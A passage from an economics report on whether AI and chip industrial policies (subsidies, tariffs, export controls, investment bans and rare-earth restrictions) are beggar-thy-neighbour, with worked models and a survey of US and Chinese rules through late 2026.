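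The foreign country could pay home to stop. A payment of 2 would leave home with 2 instead of 1.5, and the foreign country with −2 instead of −2.5. But Rodrik points out that such payments are hard to arrange between countries. A cartel of exporters facing many small importers has no incentive to join an agreement. By the same reasoning, a country that controls a scarce AI input has less to gain from limits on export restrictions than the countries that buy that input.

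### Policies that are easy to confuse with it

Governments often call a policy beggar-thy-neighbour merely because it hurts them. The table compares the notion with four others, using Rodrik's examples.

| Notion | Country that adopts the policy | Other countries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beggar-thy-neighbour policy | Gains only because others lose | Lose more than it gains | Restricting exports of a rare metal to raise its price |
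| Policy with a harmful spillover | May gain in ways that don't depend on harm abroad | Some or all lose | Research subsidies in a country that imports high-technology goods |
| Beggar-thyself policy | Bears most of the cost | May lose too | American tariffs on steel in the name of national security |
| Enrich-thy-neighbour policy | May gain or lose | Gain in total, though some lose | Export subsidies |
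| Contribution to a global public good | Bears the cost but gets only a small part of the benefit | Gain, whether or not they contribute | Cutting carbon emissions |

A harmful spillover is not enough to make a policy beggar-thy-neighbour, because even policies that economists admire harm some people abroad. Rodrik gives the example of a large country that removes its import barriers. It buys more foreign textiles and cars, which raises their prices for other importing countries. As far as he knows, nobody has ever used this as a reason to limit a country's freedom to open its markets.

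A beggar-thyself policy mainly harms the country that adopts it, though it can also hurt foreigners. If a health ministry makes hospitals buy a weak domestic AI system, a foreign developer loses sales, while domestic taxpayers and patients get worse service for their money. Rodrik lists data localisation among policies that have negative or ambiguous effects at home and usually harm other countries too. When such policies fail, he mostly blames national politics. This may not reassure foreigners, since a government can keep a harmful policy for years if the domestic firms that benefit have more influence than the people it hurts.

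Rodrik calls export subsidies a "gift" to the rest of the world, because foreign customers gain more from the lower prices than rival producers lose. In the Project Syndicate column he says the same of China's support for solar and wind power, batteries and electric vehicles, which cut costs for foreign producers and prices for foreign consumers. A government that paid for an AI model that anyone could download for free would likewise help users abroad and hurt rival developers. But the classification can change if subsidised firms drive out their competitors and then raise prices, because the foreign customers who gained at first will then lose.

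A global public good benefits every country, including those that do nothing to provide it. Suppose there are 100 equal countries, and each can spend 1 on published research into preventing AI accidents. Each contribution produces benefits of 5, spread evenly, so the country that pays gets back only 0.05. No country would pay on its own, but if all of them paid, each would gain a net 4. Beggar-thy-neighbour policy is a different problem, because governments do too much of something that harms other countries rather than too little of something that helps them. Rodrik argues that free trade is not a public good in this sense, because a small country gains from opening its own market whatever other countries do.

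### Broader uses of the term

Under Aaronson's looser definition, a policy can be beggar-thy-neighbour even if its benefit at home does not depend on harming other countries and the world as a whole does not lose. She knows of no other case where one country has denied another so many components of a product as the United States has denied China. She also notes that the United States has not denied them to other authoritarian states, such as Saudi Arabia.

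Aaronson's definition works well for identifying conflicts, since a country that loses sales or access to chips is likely to object whatever the effect on the world as a whole. But it also covers a research subsidy that helps domestic firms win foreign customers, even if other countries' consumers gain more than their producers lose. Aaronson finds that export controls often damage the country that imposes them. If that damage outweighs the benefit, the controls meet neither her definition nor Rodrik's, because the country makes no net gain at its neighbour's expense.

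Michael Pettis, who writes on trade for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, ties the term to trade surpluses. In an interview with Jacobin, *Remaking Globalization for an Era of Trade Wars* (2025), he traces this use to Robinson, who in his account blamed persistent surpluses largely on beggar-thy-neighbour policy. He set out the argument in Carnegie Endowment's *Fighting Global Protection* (2023). If workers produce 10 per cent more but their wages stay the same, they can't afford the extra goods, so their employers sell the goods abroad. Exports rise without any rise in imports, and the weaker demand in other countries leads to higher unemployment or more debt there. Pettis makes an exception for surpluses that pay for investment in developing countries short of capital, because those countries then import more.

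On this view, many policies that seem purely domestic can be beggar-thy-neighbour. Pettis's list in the Carnegie Endowment article includes tariffs and a cheap currency, but also low pensions, weak workers' rights and overspending on infrastructure. He counts these policies whether or not WTO rules allow them. *Trade Intervention for Freer Trade* (Pettis and Hogan, 2024) argues that trade policy should aim for balanced flows instead of targeting particular violations. Pettis has also proposed simple, broad American tariffs that are not meant to protect particular industries or national champions. *The Pettis Paradigm and the Second China Shock* reports that some economists reject his way of thinking about trade.

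Pettis's definition is hard to apply to a single AI policy, because the trade balance depends on the whole economy. When he wrote the Carnegie Endowment article, China had a surplus of roughly 4 per cent of its national income and the United States had a large deficit. He would therefore have more reason to object to a Chinese AI subsidy than to an identical American one, even though the United States exports more digital services than it imports. Aaronson cites him to support the view that domestic policies to make a sector such as AI more competitive have a beggar-thy-neighbour effect. But in the 2023 article he criticises competitiveness that comes from holding down household income, and contrasts it with investment in productivity, which is what much AI spending is meant to be.

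### Could a court apply the test?

Even if Rodrik's definition is the right one for economists, the trade lawyer Simon Lester (2024) doubts, in *Beggar-Thy-Neighbor vs. Protectionism as Frameworks for the Trading System*, that anyone could turn it into a workable legal rule. He asks whether the country as a whole must benefit or only some group within it, and how anyone would show that the benefit depended on harm abroad. If a government required its hospitals to use domestic AI, for example, developers would gain at once and hospitals would lose. Judges would have to estimate the net effect on the country over many years before they could ask whether any gain depended on harming other countries.

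Lester would rather judge policies by whether they are protectionist, meaning they aim to give domestic firms an advantage over foreign competitors. The parties to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, already agree that they should not apply taxes and regulations "so as to afford protection to domestic production". He admits lawyers still argue about who must prove what, whether aims or effects matter, and when an exception is "necessary". Trade agreements also permit some protectionism, such as ordinary tariffs. But he thinks adjudicators understand the general principle and can apply it fairly easily.

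Lester is probably right about courts, because it is easier to show that a rule discriminates against foreign suppliers than to show where a country's gain comes from. But protectionism is a poor guide to harm to other countries. A rule that favours domestic AI in government purchases is protectionist even if it mainly hurts the country's own taxpayers. And a country that restricts exports of a scarce input to raise its price can harm other countries without protecting its home market. Lester acknowledges that policies affecting competition in foreign markets complicate his approach.

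Economists can roughly apply Rodrik's test by using a trade model to calculate a policy's effect on the home country twice, first with world prices fixed and then with prices free to change. If the country gains only when prices change in its favour, the gain comes from foreigners. The answer will depend on the model's assumptions, and Rodrik concedes in the Project Syndicate column that no government is likely to admit to a beggar-thy-neighbour policy. Still, negotiators need less certainty than a court does. They could use the test to choose which policies to limit, then write the limits in terms a court can check, such as a maximum cut in exports.

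### How to tell whether the world loses

A policy is beggar-thy-neighbour only if it makes the world worse off, and whether it does depends on how one measures global welfare. The simplest measure is total income, which counts a dollar the same whoever receives it. If a policy raises incomes in a rich country by $12 billion and lowers them in a poor country by $1 billion, global welfare by this measure rises by $11 billion.

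That result doesn't reflect how much more a dollar matters to a poor person. A common adjustment is to weight each dollar in inverse proportion to the recipient's income. If people in the rich country earn $80,000 a year and people in the poor one $4,000, a dollar in the poor country counts 20 times as much. The poor country's loss of $1 billion then outweighs the rich country's gain of $12 billion, so the same policy lowers global welfare.

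The choice matters for AI because the countries that subsidise it are mostly rich. Aaronson warns that developing countries need AI in order to export but must pay rents to the countries that specialise in it. Rodrik also gives some weight to distribution. He objects to tax havens partly because they shift taxes towards labour, which he describes as a poorer group.

Neither total nor weighted income includes the chance of a catastrophe, such as a pandemic that someone started with the help of AI. A third measure therefore subtracts the expected cost of catastrophes, which is their probability in a given year multiplied by the damage they would do. Suppose that an agreement to slow AI development costs 0.5 per cent of world income a year, and that a catastrophe would be as bad as losing ten years of world income. The agreement breaks even if it lowers the annual risk by:

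0.5 per cent ÷ 10 = 0.05 percentage points

That is one chance in 2,000 each year. If the agreement reduces the risk by more than this, the world gains, even though its income falls. Conversely, a policy that raises world income by 0.5 per cent leaves the world worse off if it increases the risk of catastrophe by more than this.

These inputs are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them. The agreement would have to reduce the risk by at least 0.01 percentage points if a catastrophe were as bad as losing 50 years of world income, and by at least 0.5 points if it were as bad as losing one year. Nobody can measure changes in AI risk this small, and people may reasonably refuse to value deaths in years of income. It may also be unclear whether a policy raises or lowers the risk. An export control might slow a rival's dangerous project, or it might lead the rival to take more chances,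 in which case the world could lose both income and safety.

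## Subsidies, tariffs and national champions

If export subsidies are a gift to foreign customers, as Rodrik says, it is not obvious why governments offer them. Economists found one possible reason in the early 1980s, when many people believed such subsidies had worked well for Japan.

### Two exporters and one buyer

In standard trade theory, governments had no reason to subsidise exports. If many firms compete and none earns more than a normal profit, a subsidy only lets foreigners buy below cost at the taxpayers' expense. *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1984) showed that governments can have a reason to subsidise exports when a few firms share a profitable market.

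In their model, two countries have one firm each. The firms make the same product and sell all of it to a third country. Governments set their subsidies first, and then each firm decides how much to make, taking its rival's output as given (Cournot competition).

Suppose buyers value the first unit at 12 more than it costs to make, and the price falls by 1 with each unit sold. If the two firms together sell Q units, they earn a margin of 12 − Q on each unit. Without subsidies each firm makes 4 units, so the margin is 4 and each country earns 16. Buyers gain Q²/2, or 32, because most units are worth more to them than they pay.

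Now the home government pays its firm 3 for every unit. The firm expands to 6 units, and the foreign firm, facing a lower price, cuts back to 3. The margin falls to 3, so the home country earns 18 and the foreign country earns 9. The subsidy payment cancels out within the home country because the firm receives what taxpayers pay.

| | Home | Foreign | Buyers | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
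| Home subsidises by 3 | 18 | 9 | 40.5 | 67.5 |
| Both subsidise by 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 | 46.08 | 69.12 |
| Both tax exports by 3 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

Home gains only because the foreign firm cuts its output. If that firm kept making 4 units, home's subsidised firm would make 5.5, the margin would fall to 2.5, and home would earn 13.75 instead of 16. The home firm could not force the cut merely by announcing that it would make 6 units. The subsidy makes that threat credible, because without it the home firm would do best by making only 4.5 units when its rival makes 3.

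The foreign government has the same incentive, and when both act, each settles on a subsidy of 2.4. Both countries then earn less than they did before either subsidised, but a country that dropped its subsidy alone would earn even less, 10.24 instead of 11.52. The exporting countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. Buyers gain 14.08 while the two exporting countries together lose 8.96, so the world total rises from 64 to 69.12. It rises because the two firms had kept the price above the cost of production, and the subsidies push it closer to that cost.

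The subsidy therefore meets only half of Rodrik's test for a beggar-thy-neighbour policy. Home's gain depends on the foreign firm's loss, but the world as a whole gains. If the exporting countries agreed to stop subsidising, they would gain and their customers would lose. Brander and Spencer point out that the exporting countries would gain even more by acting as a cartel and jointly taxing exports, as the last row shows.

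If the buying country's government sets a tariff while the two exporting countries set subsidies, the paper's formulas give subsidies of about 1.7 and a tariff of about 3.4. The buying country then gets 47.0, including the tariff revenue, and the exporters get 5.9 each. The world total falls to 58.8, less than with no intervention.

Even a country that subsidises alone gains little relative to what it spends. Home spends 18 on the subsidy and ends up 2 better off. If raising taxes costs the economy more than 11 cents for every dollar collected, a subsidy of this size makes home poorer, although a smaller one might still leave it better off. Brander and Spencer themselves warn of this, and add that any plausible argument for subsidies encourages firms to lobby for them.

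### When firms compete on price

The case for the subsidy also depends on how the firms compete. Eaton and Grossman's *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* found that a subsidy is often the best policy when firms choose how much to produce, but an export tax is generally best when they set prices.

When firms compete on price, a subsidised firm will cut its price and its rival will respond by cutting too, so both earn less. A tax has the opposite effect. Suppose production costs nothing and each firm sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. Without intervention, both charge 4 and earn 32. If the home government taxes exports by 0.54 a unit, its firm raises its price, the rival raises its own by less, and home earns 32.14, counting the tax revenue. A subsidy of the same size would leave home with 31.57. The foreign country also gains from the tax,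 and both countries' gains come from the higher prices buyers pay.

A government would therefore have to know how an industry's firms compete before it could choose between a subsidy and a tax. Bian, Head and Orr remark that industries "do not have labels" showing this. AI probably involves competition on both quantity and price. A chip factory takes years to build, so chipmakers commit to quantities long before they sell. Developers of AI models publish prices and can change them overnight, which looks more like price competition, at least while they have enough computing power to serve every customer. A government might then gain from subsidising chips and lose from subsidising models.

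### Drawing researchers and capital from abroad

The firms in Brander and Spencer's model compete only for customers. AI firms also compete for researchers and investors, who can move from one country to another. In *Tariffs and Technological Hegemony* (2025, revised January 2026), Fornaro and Wolf study how a tariff affects that competition.

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, high-tech firms use researchers and venture capital to improve their products, and the world's supply of researchers and capital is fixed. Some of what a firm learns spreads to other firms nearby, which don't pay for it. If a researcher's work is worth $1 million a year to her employer and another $1 million to other firms in the same country, employers will bid her pay up to about $1 million, and the host country keeps the rest as a technological rent. Fornaro and Wolf assume that research returns twice as much to society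 as to the firm that pays for it, the low end of an estimate of two to four times for American companies.

A tariff on high-tech imports can capture these rents. Foreign firms sell less in the country that imposes it, so they have less reason to fund research, and researchers and capital move to that country's firms. At first the country becomes less productive because its producers use fewer foreign inputs. Over the following years, its technology improves and its high-tech firms earn more, while the other country falls further behind.

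Fornaro and Wolf model a case where the home country starts 50 per cent ahead in technology and imposes a tariff of 52.7 per cent. Home's welfare rises by the equivalent of a permanent 1.19 per cent increase in consumption, while the foreign country loses 1.47 per cent and the world loses 0.13 per cent. If knowledge didn't spread between firms, there would be no rents to take and the tariff would make home poorer. The tariff therefore meets both conditions of Rodrik's test, unlike the export subsidy.

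The tariff is so high because it has to deter retaliation. If the foreign country were certain to keep its market open, even a tiny tariff would bring in all the researchers. But the foreign country could win them back by setting a slightly higher tariff. If the home country sets its tariff at 52.7 per cent, the foreign country would lose more in imports by exceeding it than it would gain. If tariffs are capped at 25.6 per cent, retaliation is worthwhile, so both countries impose the maximum and each loses about 1.7 per cent.

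Tariffs can also backfire if they fall on things researchers need. Fornaro and Wolf cite American visa fees for highly skilled workers as an example, and note that the United States had exempted computer parts from its tariffs. A leading country that taxes research inputs gradually loses its rents.

The figures show what the mechanism could do under reasonable assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, all research leaves the foreign country because nothing holds it there. Real researchers have ties of family and language that can keep them in place, and the paper's appendix finds a weaker effect when moving inputs between countries is costly.

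Fornaro and Wolf think that governments should promote innovation with research subsidies or public research programmes instead of tariffs. Firms do too little research because they capture only part of its value, and a subsidy corrects this directly. A tariff does so only by making foreign technology more expensive for the country's own producers. But they leave a full comparison of policies to later work. In their model, the world's supply of researchers is fixed, so a country that hires more of them gains exactly what the other loses. That is better for the world than a tariff, but no better for the country that loses its researchers. A subsidy helps both countries only if it trains more researchers or if the results spread abroad.

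An older model, from Spencer and Brander's *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (1983), is less favourable to research subsidies. In it, each producing country has an incentive to subsidise research to capture profitable industries, but the producing countries end up jointly worse off than they could be. As with export subsidies, this result covers only the producing countries, so it does not settle whether the world as a whole loses.

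The effect abroad also depends on what the subsidising country does with its extra income. In *Industrial Policies, Global Imbalances and Technological Hegemony*, Cesa-Bianchi, Ferrero and colleagues (2026) model a country that subsidises high-tech production while holding down its people's consumption. It exports much more than it imports, and the rest of the world runs trade deficits. Workers in the deficit countries move into local services, which have little scope for new technology, and innovation slows. If the subsidising country lets its people spend the extra income, it does not run this surplus. The argument is close to Pettis's, except that the damage is to productivity instead of jobs. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues recommend that the deficit countries subsidise innovation, and doubt that broad tariffs would reduce the deficits.

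### What models of the world economy find

Small models show how a policy could help or harm but don't measure the size of the effect. Three teams have estimated it with models of the whole world economy, and they seem to reach opposite conclusions. In all three models, industries in different countries buy inputs from each other, and an industry's costs in a country fall as it grows there. All three teams measure welfare by real income after taxpayers have paid for the subsidies.

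In 2015 China announced "Made in China 2025", a plan to develop advanced industries, including information technology, robotics and electric vehicles. Ju, Ma and colleagues, in *Trade wars and industrial policy competitions*, found that subsidies for these industries tend to help both China and the United States. They lacked complete data on China's actual support, so they calculated the single subsidy rate that would benefit China most, 7.96 per cent of sales. At this rate the industries' output in China grows by 46 per cent. Chinese welfare rises by 2.47 per cent and American welfare by 0.44 per cent, while Japan loses 0.13 per cent.

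The United States gains even though its output in these industries falls by nearly 13 per cent. Shrinking makes its factories less efficient, which lowers welfare by 0.84 per cent, but cheaper consumer goods raise welfare by 0.88 per cent and cheaper inputs by another 0.38. Japan loses because damage to its factories lowers welfare by 1.35 per cent, which is more than it gains from lower prices.

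Ju and colleagues also calculated the effects of the direct subsidies that Chinese firms reported to the tax authorities, which were below 0.5 per cent of revenue in every industry. These raise Chinese welfare by only 0.25 per cent and American welfare by 0.01 per cent. The headline result therefore describes a hypothetical policy. However, the hypothetical subsidies predict how Chinese manufacturing changed up to 2022 better than the reported ones do, which suggests that cheap credit, cheap land and state investment added substantially to the reported subsidies. This is only one comparison, and other forces were changing Chinese industry at the same time.

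In *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policies in the Global Economy*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) let every large economy choose its own policy. They used neural-network training methods to search for a set of policies that no country would want to change given what the others were doing. The table gives the percentage change in each economy's welfare.

| | Only the US and China subsidise | All subsidise | All subsidise and set tariffs | All set tariffs only |
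|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.28 | 1.31 | 0.26 | −1.01 |
| China | 3.31 | 2.42 | 0.52 | −2.56 |
| European Union | −0.51 | 1.03 | −0.27 | −1.80 |
| Japan | −0.61 | 1.14 | −0.42 | −2.21 |
| India | −0.50 | 2.56 | 0.27 | −1.84 |
| Brazil | −0.05 | 1.97 | 0.23 | −2.08 |
| Rest of the world | −0.44 | 1.47 | −0.62 | −2.33 |

Every country gains when all of them subsidise, because each moves workers into the industries where growth cuts costs the most, but when only the United States and China subsidise, all other countries lose. A tariff war makes every country poorer. If countries can subsidise as well as set tariffs, the average tariff in the war falls from 42 to 35 per cent, because a government that can support an industry directly has less need to protect it with tariffs.

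In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) study introduced in the first section, Rotunno and colleagues estimated that the subsidies governments actually gave between 2015 and 2023 averaged 1.8 per cent of value added in goods industries in China, 1.3 per cent in the United States and 0.6 per cent in the EU. Worldwide, the rate in strategic industries such as electronics and pharmaceuticals rose from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent over the period, ending at twice the rate in other goods industries.

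In the model, these changes raise real wages in most countries, and most of all in China. But the subsidies cost taxpayers more than workers gain, so real income falls in most countries and in the world as a whole. China's electronics exports grow by about 20 per cent, while employment in electronics falls by 6 per cent in the United States and 2 per cent in the EU.

Tariffs make the result worse. Average American tariffs on Chinese goods rose from 3 per cent in 2015 to 31 per cent in March 2026, and Chinese tariffs on American goods from 6 to 27 per cent. Rotunno and colleagues find that the subsidies and these tariffs together lower global real income by 0.3 per cent. Revenue from the recent tariffs leaves the United States slightly better off, but only because hardly any country except China has retaliated. American exports in strategic industries still fall further.

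### Why the studies disagree

The main reason is that the first two teams mostly estimated how much a well-informed government could gain from ideal subsidies, while the IMF team studied the results of real ones. A government that chooses its subsidy to maximise national income will never choose one that lowers it, because it could always choose no subsidy.

Wang and colleagues tested how much precision matters in setting subsidies. In 1,000 simulations, they set China's subsidy in each industry at random, from a tenth of the best rate to nearly double it, while other countries made no mistakes. China gained little and in many cases lost. Overshooting did more harm than undershooting, because the government pays for the excess as well as distorting the economy.

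The best subsidy also depends on the strength of scale effects. The figures in the first two studies imply that doubling the workforce of a country's computer and electrical equipment industry cuts its unit costs by about 32 per cent, if wages and input prices stay the same. For machinery, the cut is 8 per cent. Using other economists' estimates, which are smaller and vary less between industries, Ju and colleagues find that China's best subsidy drops from 7.96 to 1.07 per cent. They also find that without scale effects, China would lose by subsidising these industries.

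Scale effects alone can't explain the disagreement, however, because Rotunno and colleagues still found a global loss when they used the same estimates as the first two studies. All three studies also deduct the cost to taxpayers, so that doesn't explain it either. The difference is whether the subsidies bring enough benefit to justify their cost. The American and European governments gave much of their subsidy money to industries such as agriculture, where growth brings few savings. China targeted its subsidies better, but they also lowered the prices of its exports, so foreign customers received part of the benefit.

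Ju and colleagues find that Chinese subsidies alone help the EU a little, whereas in the table above, subsidies by both China and the United States hurt it. One likely reason is that two large economies rather than one are drawing production away from the rest. Another is that both countries target their subsidies more precisely in the table. When Ju and colleagues let China give more to industries with stronger scale effects, China's gain rose from 2.47 to 3.92 per cent, but the EU's gain halved and India's became a small loss.

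Together, the studies suggest that well-aimed subsidies can raise world income, especially if many countries use them, but that the subsidies of 2015 to 2023 probably lowered it. The findings are more consistent for tariffs, which almost always reduce world income.

### From factories to AI models

All three studies are mainly about manufacturing. They cover chips and servers as part of electronics, where they assume strong scale effects. AI models and cloud computing are services, and Rotunno and colleagues assume that services receive no subsidies and have no economies of scale. They say that scale effects in services need more research. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to subsidies for chip factories but a poor guide to subsidies for AI developers.

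In the trade models, each industry also has many competing firms, which earn no lasting profits. Few companies can afford the high fixed cost of training a leading AI model, so AI developers are more like Brander and Spencer's two exporters. In the trade models, a firm's costs fall when its whole national industry grows, wherever the customers are. An AI developer instead spreads its own training costs over its own users, so a country that subsidises three developers may pay for the same training three times.

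The trade models also compare two long-run states of the economy and leave out the years in between. A chip plant may stay in use long enough for that comparison to make sense, but an AI model may not, because prices fall quickly and open-source competitors catch up fast.

If anyone can download a free model as good as the two exporters' products in the earlier example, the exporters can charge no more than the cost of running it. Their margin disappears, buyers gain 72 instead of 32, and a subsidy has no profits left to shift. The 72 excludes the cost of training the free model, which someone still has to pay.

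Free models also weaken the case for the high-tech tariff. Developers anywhere can study and adapt a published model, whereas Fornaro and Wolf assume that knowledge spreads only to firms in the same country. Customs officers can't tax downloads. Some knowledge still stays local, such as how to run a very large training project, so the rents may shrink but not disappear.

### What governments have committed

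Large announced totals often include money governments haven't spent and may never spend. In the United States, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for chip factories, and by January 2025 the Commerce Department had signed final awards for more than $30 billion of it. Congress also gave chipmakers a tax credit worth 25 per cent of what they invest, and raised it to 35 per cent in 2025. Rotunno and colleagues leave out tax breaks and cheap loans, so their estimates exclude this credit and much Chinese support.

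China relies more on state investment funds. Its third national semiconductor fund, set up in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. A separate AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. These sums overstate the subsidy, because a fund buys shares and may get its money back. The subsidy is the extra return that private investors would have demanded for taking the same risk.

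The EU's announced figure is the largest and the least certain, because the European Commission expected private investors to provide €150 billion of the €200 billion. The plan that Aaronson listed, called InvestAI, dates from February 2025 and sets aside €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI models.

These sums can't be added up or ranked, because one consists of signed grants, another of capital and the third mostly of hoped-for private investment. Most of the American and Chinese money is for chips, which are used in phones and cars as well as AI data centres.

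### Champions and market concentration

Subsidies can concentrate an industry in one country without concentrating it in one firm. Rotunno and colleagues estimate that subsidies granted from 2015 to 2023 would eventually raise China's share of world electronics exports from 39 to 45 per cent. Buyers would depend more on China, but they could still choose among many Chinese firms.

A national champion's effect on prices depends on whether its rivals survive. In the first example, home's subsidised firm supplies two thirds of the market instead of half, yet buyers pay less than before. Suppose each firm also has a fixed cost of 10, such as the cost of training a model. When home subsidises its firm, the foreign firm earns only 9 before paying its fixed cost, so it closes. If home then ends the subsidy, its champion, now a monopolist, sells 6 units at a margin of 6, and the foreign firm may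 find it too expensive to return.

Compared with before the subsidy, home is 20 better off, the foreign country 6 worse off and buyers 14 worse off. Total world income stays at 44, because saving one fixed cost of 10 offsets the 10 lost through higher prices. But the monopoly does harm by any measure that gives extra weight to buyers in poorer countries.

Competition between domestic firms can sometimes achieve the same result as a subsidy. If the home country had two unsubsidised firms in the original example, each of the three firms would make 3 units. The home country would gain 18, the foreign country 9 and buyers 40.5, the same as with one home firm and a subsidy of 3. Brander and Spencer note that having more domestic firms weakens the case for a subsidy, and in this example a second firm removes it. This works only where fixed costs are low enough for both domestic firms to survive,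 which is more likely for companies that build products on AI models than for those that train the largest models.

Governments may also become less willing to restrain a champion once they own part of it. In August 2025 the American government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly from grants it had promised but not yet paid. If Intel does well, taxpayers recover some of the subsidy. But the government also profits when Intel charges more, and it has a financial reason to steer buyers away from Intel's competitors, foreign or American.

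## Export controls and investment bans

A subsidy strengthens domestic firms directly, while an export control keeps foreign firms from buying something they need. The United States has built the most elaborate of these controls, on advanced AI chips. China restricts exports of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, and also limits its own companies' purchases of American chips.

### How American chip controls work

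The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence, and for which countries. It reviews applications to sell the most advanced chips to China under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as close to a ban. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, such as Huawei, and suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to them.

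BIS judges how advanced a chip is mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of calculations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. A chip that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit calculations a second has a TPP of 16,000, about the same as Nvidia's H200.

Any export threshold encourages chip designers to aim just below it. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia and BIS responded to each other. To stay within the October 2022 limits, Nvidia cut the speed at which its A100 and H100 chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. In 2023 BIS rewrote the thresholds to cover these too, and Nvidia released the H20. BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 in 2025, then approved sales that August on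 condition that the government received 15 per cent of the proceeds.

Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips, so a law that covered only goods made in America would miss most of them. So American law also covers foreign goods that contain more than a minimal share of American content. The "foreign direct product rule" adds goods that companies make with American technology, software or equipment, even if no part of the product is American. If a Taiwanese factory uses American machines to make an advanced chip for a company in Shanghai, the factory may need permission from the American government.

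This gives the United States influence over its allies' companies as well as its own. The Biden administration negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would use the foreign direct product rule to force allies to adopt comparable controls, according to Capstone's *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*.

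### The rules in late 2026

The main rules on advanced chips as of late November 2026 are as follows.

| Transaction | American rule |
|---|---|
| Selling the most powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, to China | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Exporting chips of the H200's class from the United States to China | Licence, which BIS considers case by case |
| Selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
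| Selling advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Licence, unless the buyer qualifies as American-owned |
| Supplying a data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies a large amount of computing power | Licence |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions of the case-by-case policy for the H200, which dates from January 2026. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number the exporter has shipped to American users.

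The rules on data centres and the five added countries took effect on 19 November. Until then, Chinese companies could often rent abroad the chips they couldn't buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP, which is about 750 H200s. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, with writing the rule.

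Two days before the rule took effect, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The permission therefore remained in place after its main user had given it up.

### Charging for permission

The 25 per cent that the US government collects on H200 sales is legally an import tariff. The chips come from Taiwan and must be tested in the United States before they go to China, so customs officers collect the tariff when the chips enter the country. Importers don't pay it on chips for American data centres and most other domestic uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* concludes that it would be unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the country.

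The arrangement may be unlawful. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the law on export controls forbids fees in connection with licence applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds arguments on both sides, but points out that chipmakers have little reason to sue, because the government could refuse the licences if it lost.

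The payment is economically closer to beggar-thy-neighbour policy than an outright ban is. If Nvidia raises its Chinese prices to cover the tariff, Chinese buyers pay the American Treasury, and the United States gains at their expense. Some of them will also buy fewer chips, which benefits nobody. If competition from Huawei keeps Nvidia from raising its prices, Nvidia's shareholders pay instead, and most of the money is transferred within the United States.

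The payment also weakens the security case for the controls, because charging the buyer 25 per cent more doesn't make a chip less useful to an army. The administration could justify allowing some sales on the grounds that the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip and that the volume cap limits the danger, but this wouldn't explain the fee.

### Limits on investment in China

In 2023 President Biden also ordered limits on American investment in advanced chips and certain types of AI in China, and the rule implementing them followed in 2024. Congress had considered restricting outbound investment in an earlier law but weakened or dropped the proposals, partly because of pressure from business, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

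The limits on American investment probably hurt China less than the chip controls do. Blackwell chips are hard to replace, but a chip developer in Shanghai that loses American money can raise it elsewhere, especially with help from China's state semiconductor funds. It may still lose the advice, contacts and foreign customers that experienced investors bring.

An investment ban could still be beggar-thy-neighbour policy on purely economic grounds. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, venture capital creates knowledge that benefits other firms in the same country, so a country that keeps its capital at home gains what the other country loses. But American investors who can't buy shares in a Chinese start-up may put their money into a French or Indian one. The United States then gives up the Chinese returns, and the knowledge benefits a third country instead.

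### China's controls on rare earths and foreign chips

Export controls on rare earths fit Rodrik's definition most easily. Suppose foreign buyers would pay 20 for the first tonne and 1 less for each further tonne, and mining costs 4 a tonne. With free trade, they buy 16 tonnes at a price of 4 and gain 128 in total. If China, as the only supplier, limits exports to 8 tonnes, the price rises to 12. China makes a profit of 64, foreign buyers lose 96, and the world is 32 worse off.

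A complete ban would bring in no export revenue, because China would have nothing to sell at the higher price. China could still gain, as Rodrik mentions in his Project Syndicate column, because its manufacturers would go on buying the metal cheaply while their foreign competitors went without, and so could take those competitors' customers. This gain also depends on harm to other countries.

China has used its controls largely to bargain. It restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets partly in retaliation for American controls. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS dropped a licence requirement on chip-design software in July 2025, after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports to American firms. China got this concession by causing a shortage, so its gain depended on harm to others. It is less clear whether the world as a whole lost, because the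 bargain ended two restrictions. Some former American officials objected that their government had always refused to trade security controls for commercial favours. If exporting the software really threatened American security, access to magnets did not justify dropping the requirement.

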